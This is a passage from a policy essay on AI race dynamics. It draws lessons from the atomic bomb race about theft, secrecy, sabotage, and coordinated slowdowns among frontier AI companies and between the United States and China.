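More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, partly because the runner-up is usually closer behind the leader when more teams compete. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, if capability varies between 0 and 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but about 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

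More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the teams know who is ahead and by how much. Two teams that know they are level also know that a small cut in safety will decide the race. A team that knows it is far ahead can be completely safe, but no safer than that, so the safety of lopsided races does not make up for the danger of close ones.

In this model, theft could raise the risk by shrinking the lead, by revealing to the thief how far the leader has got and, if the leader discovers it, by increasing enmity. But the model leaves out anything teams might do besides race, such as sabotage a rival or make an agreement. It also leaves out the situation that successful spying creates, in which one team knows about its rival but the rival knows nothing in return.

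Other work suggests that a large lead can be dangerous too. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a hostile team that is far behind may take extreme risks because it cannot win otherwise. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in people: participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A game is weak evidence about how companies or governments behave, but the result makes it less obvious that theft always increases the danger, since a rival that has caught up might take fewer risks while the leader takes more.

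### How well the model fits the atomic race

The race to the atomic bomb had few competitors, and by the late 1940s there was a lot of enmity between them. The Soviet Union, which was behind, gave up safety for speed, most obviously when workers sorted radioactive uranium by hand to save the fuel in a leaking reactor.

But the people harmed were Soviet workers and villagers, while a disaster in the model harms every team. The one accident that could have harmed every side was a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, which some American scientists feared before the Trinity test. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million, and calculations suggested the real risk was lower. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of more than 10% rather than fall behind. If they are right, a close race could be much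 more dangerous with AI than it was with the bomb.

The atomic race also did not end when the United States built the first bomb. The Soviet Union and Britain caught up, followed, according to Ord, by France in 1960 and China in 1964. Soviet spying affected how soon there was a second nuclear power, but there would have been one anyway. If rivals can also catch up later in AI, a leader has less reason to risk everything on being first than it does in the model.

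The historical evidence on how knowledge of a rival's progress affects racing is mixed. American officials sped up after they detected the Soviet test, as the model would predict. Before that, they knew little about Soviet progress and assumed they had years to spare. But the United States had begun the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, and the German project turned out to be tiny. Because the Americans knew little about either program, they worried too much about Germany and too little about the Soviet Union. The model assumes that uninformed teams judge the odds correctly, which real governments often fail to do.

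The Fuchs case partly supports the idea that secrecy makes rivals assume the worst. In February 1950, an American general guessed that the Soviets might already be making hydrogen bombs, but this was after two shocks, the Soviet test and the news about Fuchs. Before them, the Soviet project had been just as secret, yet the CIA had worried too little about it.

### What the United States did with its lead

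The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical test of what a leader does with extra time. The United States tried to reach an agreement through the Baruch Plan, but the talks failed. More time would probably not have helped, because neither government was moving towards terms that the other would accept.

While the United States was ahead, Truman enlarged the nuclear stockpile but held down the defence budget, and he did not make the hydrogen bomb a priority until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner, because a government that felt secure was in less of a hurry. But Truman was trying to save money, not to be careful about the hydrogen bomb, and a company whose income depends on having the best model cannot relax in the same way.

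The atomic case is a poor test of whether a lead would make AI itself safer, because American scientists had a working bomb in 1945 and did not need several more years to find out whether they could control it. AI researchers might use extra time to learn whether they can control their systems, even if governments reached no agreements.

Aschenbrenner also uses an earlier example, in which secrecy protected a lead. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then wrongly concluded that it couldn't, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake ultimately doomed the German bomb. It certainly set the project back, but such a small project would have struggled to build the necessary plants even with the right material. The story is still good evidence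 that withholding one result can greatly delay a rival, especially one that has made a mistake the result would have exposed.

### Whether the Soviet bomb restrained the United States

Restraint in using a weapon is different from restraint in developing one. The Soviet bomb may have made American leaders more reluctant to use theirs, but it also led Truman to start the hydrogen bomb programme that Stalin then matched.

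Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on a rival being able to restrain development, and the early Cold War offers little evidence for that. Truman rejected a preventive war against the Soviet Union. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China still tested its first bomb in 1964. The treaty on missile defences that they take as a model came 23 years after the first Soviet test, when the United States and the Soviet Union had enough weapons to destroy each other.

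Their idea might work better for AI, because hackers may be able to disrupt a training run without killing anyone. But the American and Soviet governments knew that an attack would mean war, which gave them a strong reason not to try. If sabotage seems easy and deniable, governments may do it more often, and each attack would give the victim a reason to retaliate. In *AI 2027*, for example, the American attack fails to stop the Chinese developer and makes both countries more hostile.

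### Shutting out partners and researchers

If tight security led others to start their own projects, there would be more competitors, which increases the risk in most versions of the race model. The McMahon Act is a weak example because Britain had already approved its plutonium plant when Congress cut off its access to American nuclear information. AI companies and allied governments that lost access to American models would probably build more of their own technology, but some would do so anyway.

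Shutting out individual researchers could be more damaging. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, in 1955 on unproven suspicions, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. An AI researcher who goes home because of an American company's new security rules would take their research taste with them, which is hard to steal. Companies have good reason to restrict access to the weights, but excluding people by nationality could help a rival more than it protects the company.

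### Companies that are close together

The nuclear arms race had one leader and one serious challenger in 1949, whereas several private companies are close together in AI. At the start of 2026, AI Futures Project saw a few developers competing for the lead. Its scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore puts two American competitors only one month behind the leader, while *AI 2027* had one company dominating the American race.

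A company whose competitors are a month behind has almost no time for caution before they catch up, even if it keeps Chinese spies from stealing its weights. If the American companies slowed down together, they could take as much time as their joint lead over the best foreign developer allowed. Protecting that joint lead is a better argument for security than protecting a single company's lead, but it depends on the companies agreeing to slow down.

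Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much such an agreement would matter. He models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Each company gains from finishing first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

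With three companies racing, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint benefit, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety research, without limiting speed, reduces the risk only to 54%. If one company slows down alone, the others only partly match it.

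These numbers illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he sets the strength of competition so that racing companies behave as he assumes. The model also depends on safety research making each later stage less dangerous. If companies learned nothing useful while they waited, slowing down would mean more months exposed to dangerous AI.

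Gan finds that if every company published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because none could get ahead. Theft would therefore have the same effect if every company could immediately steal everything from all the others. Real theft is slower and more one-sided, so the thief can still hope to win. Gan's result differs from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* because sharing a discovery removes a lead, while learning how capable a rival is only reveals it.

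### Pacing and cooperation in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slowdown to gain "an extra year or two". Spies probably saved the Soviet Union about that much time, so a theft on that scale could cancel the entire gain. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to accepting outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

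Amodei's willingness to ask for a slowdown while heading a leading company is significant, and it makes it harder to argue that leaders care only about speed. But evaluators slow a company down only if it acts on what they find. A company that slows research may lose its commercial lead, and Gan cites Amodei's own essay for this objection. Amodei's readiness to slow down therefore depends partly on what his competitors do.

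The companies took their first joint step on 29 September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. He thinks the audits could lower the risk, but that each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

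A limit on American companies would also be hard to defend in Washington if China seemed likely to overtake them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Better security would weaken this objection by making it harder for China to catch up through theft. An agreement with China would weaken it more, because both countries would then slow down.

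Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, to hold a dialogue on AI. This is a better start than Washington and Moscow made after Hiroshima, but a dialogue is still far from a limit that either side could check.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend keeping capabilities private in some situations, but add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. A government could reduce this conflict by protecting weights and training methods while letting inspectors see how much compute each project uses. The Soviet Union objected to inspections in 1946, when it was behind and had a secret project to hide. China might object for the same reasons, and would have less incentive to accept inspections if it thought it could steal the leading models.
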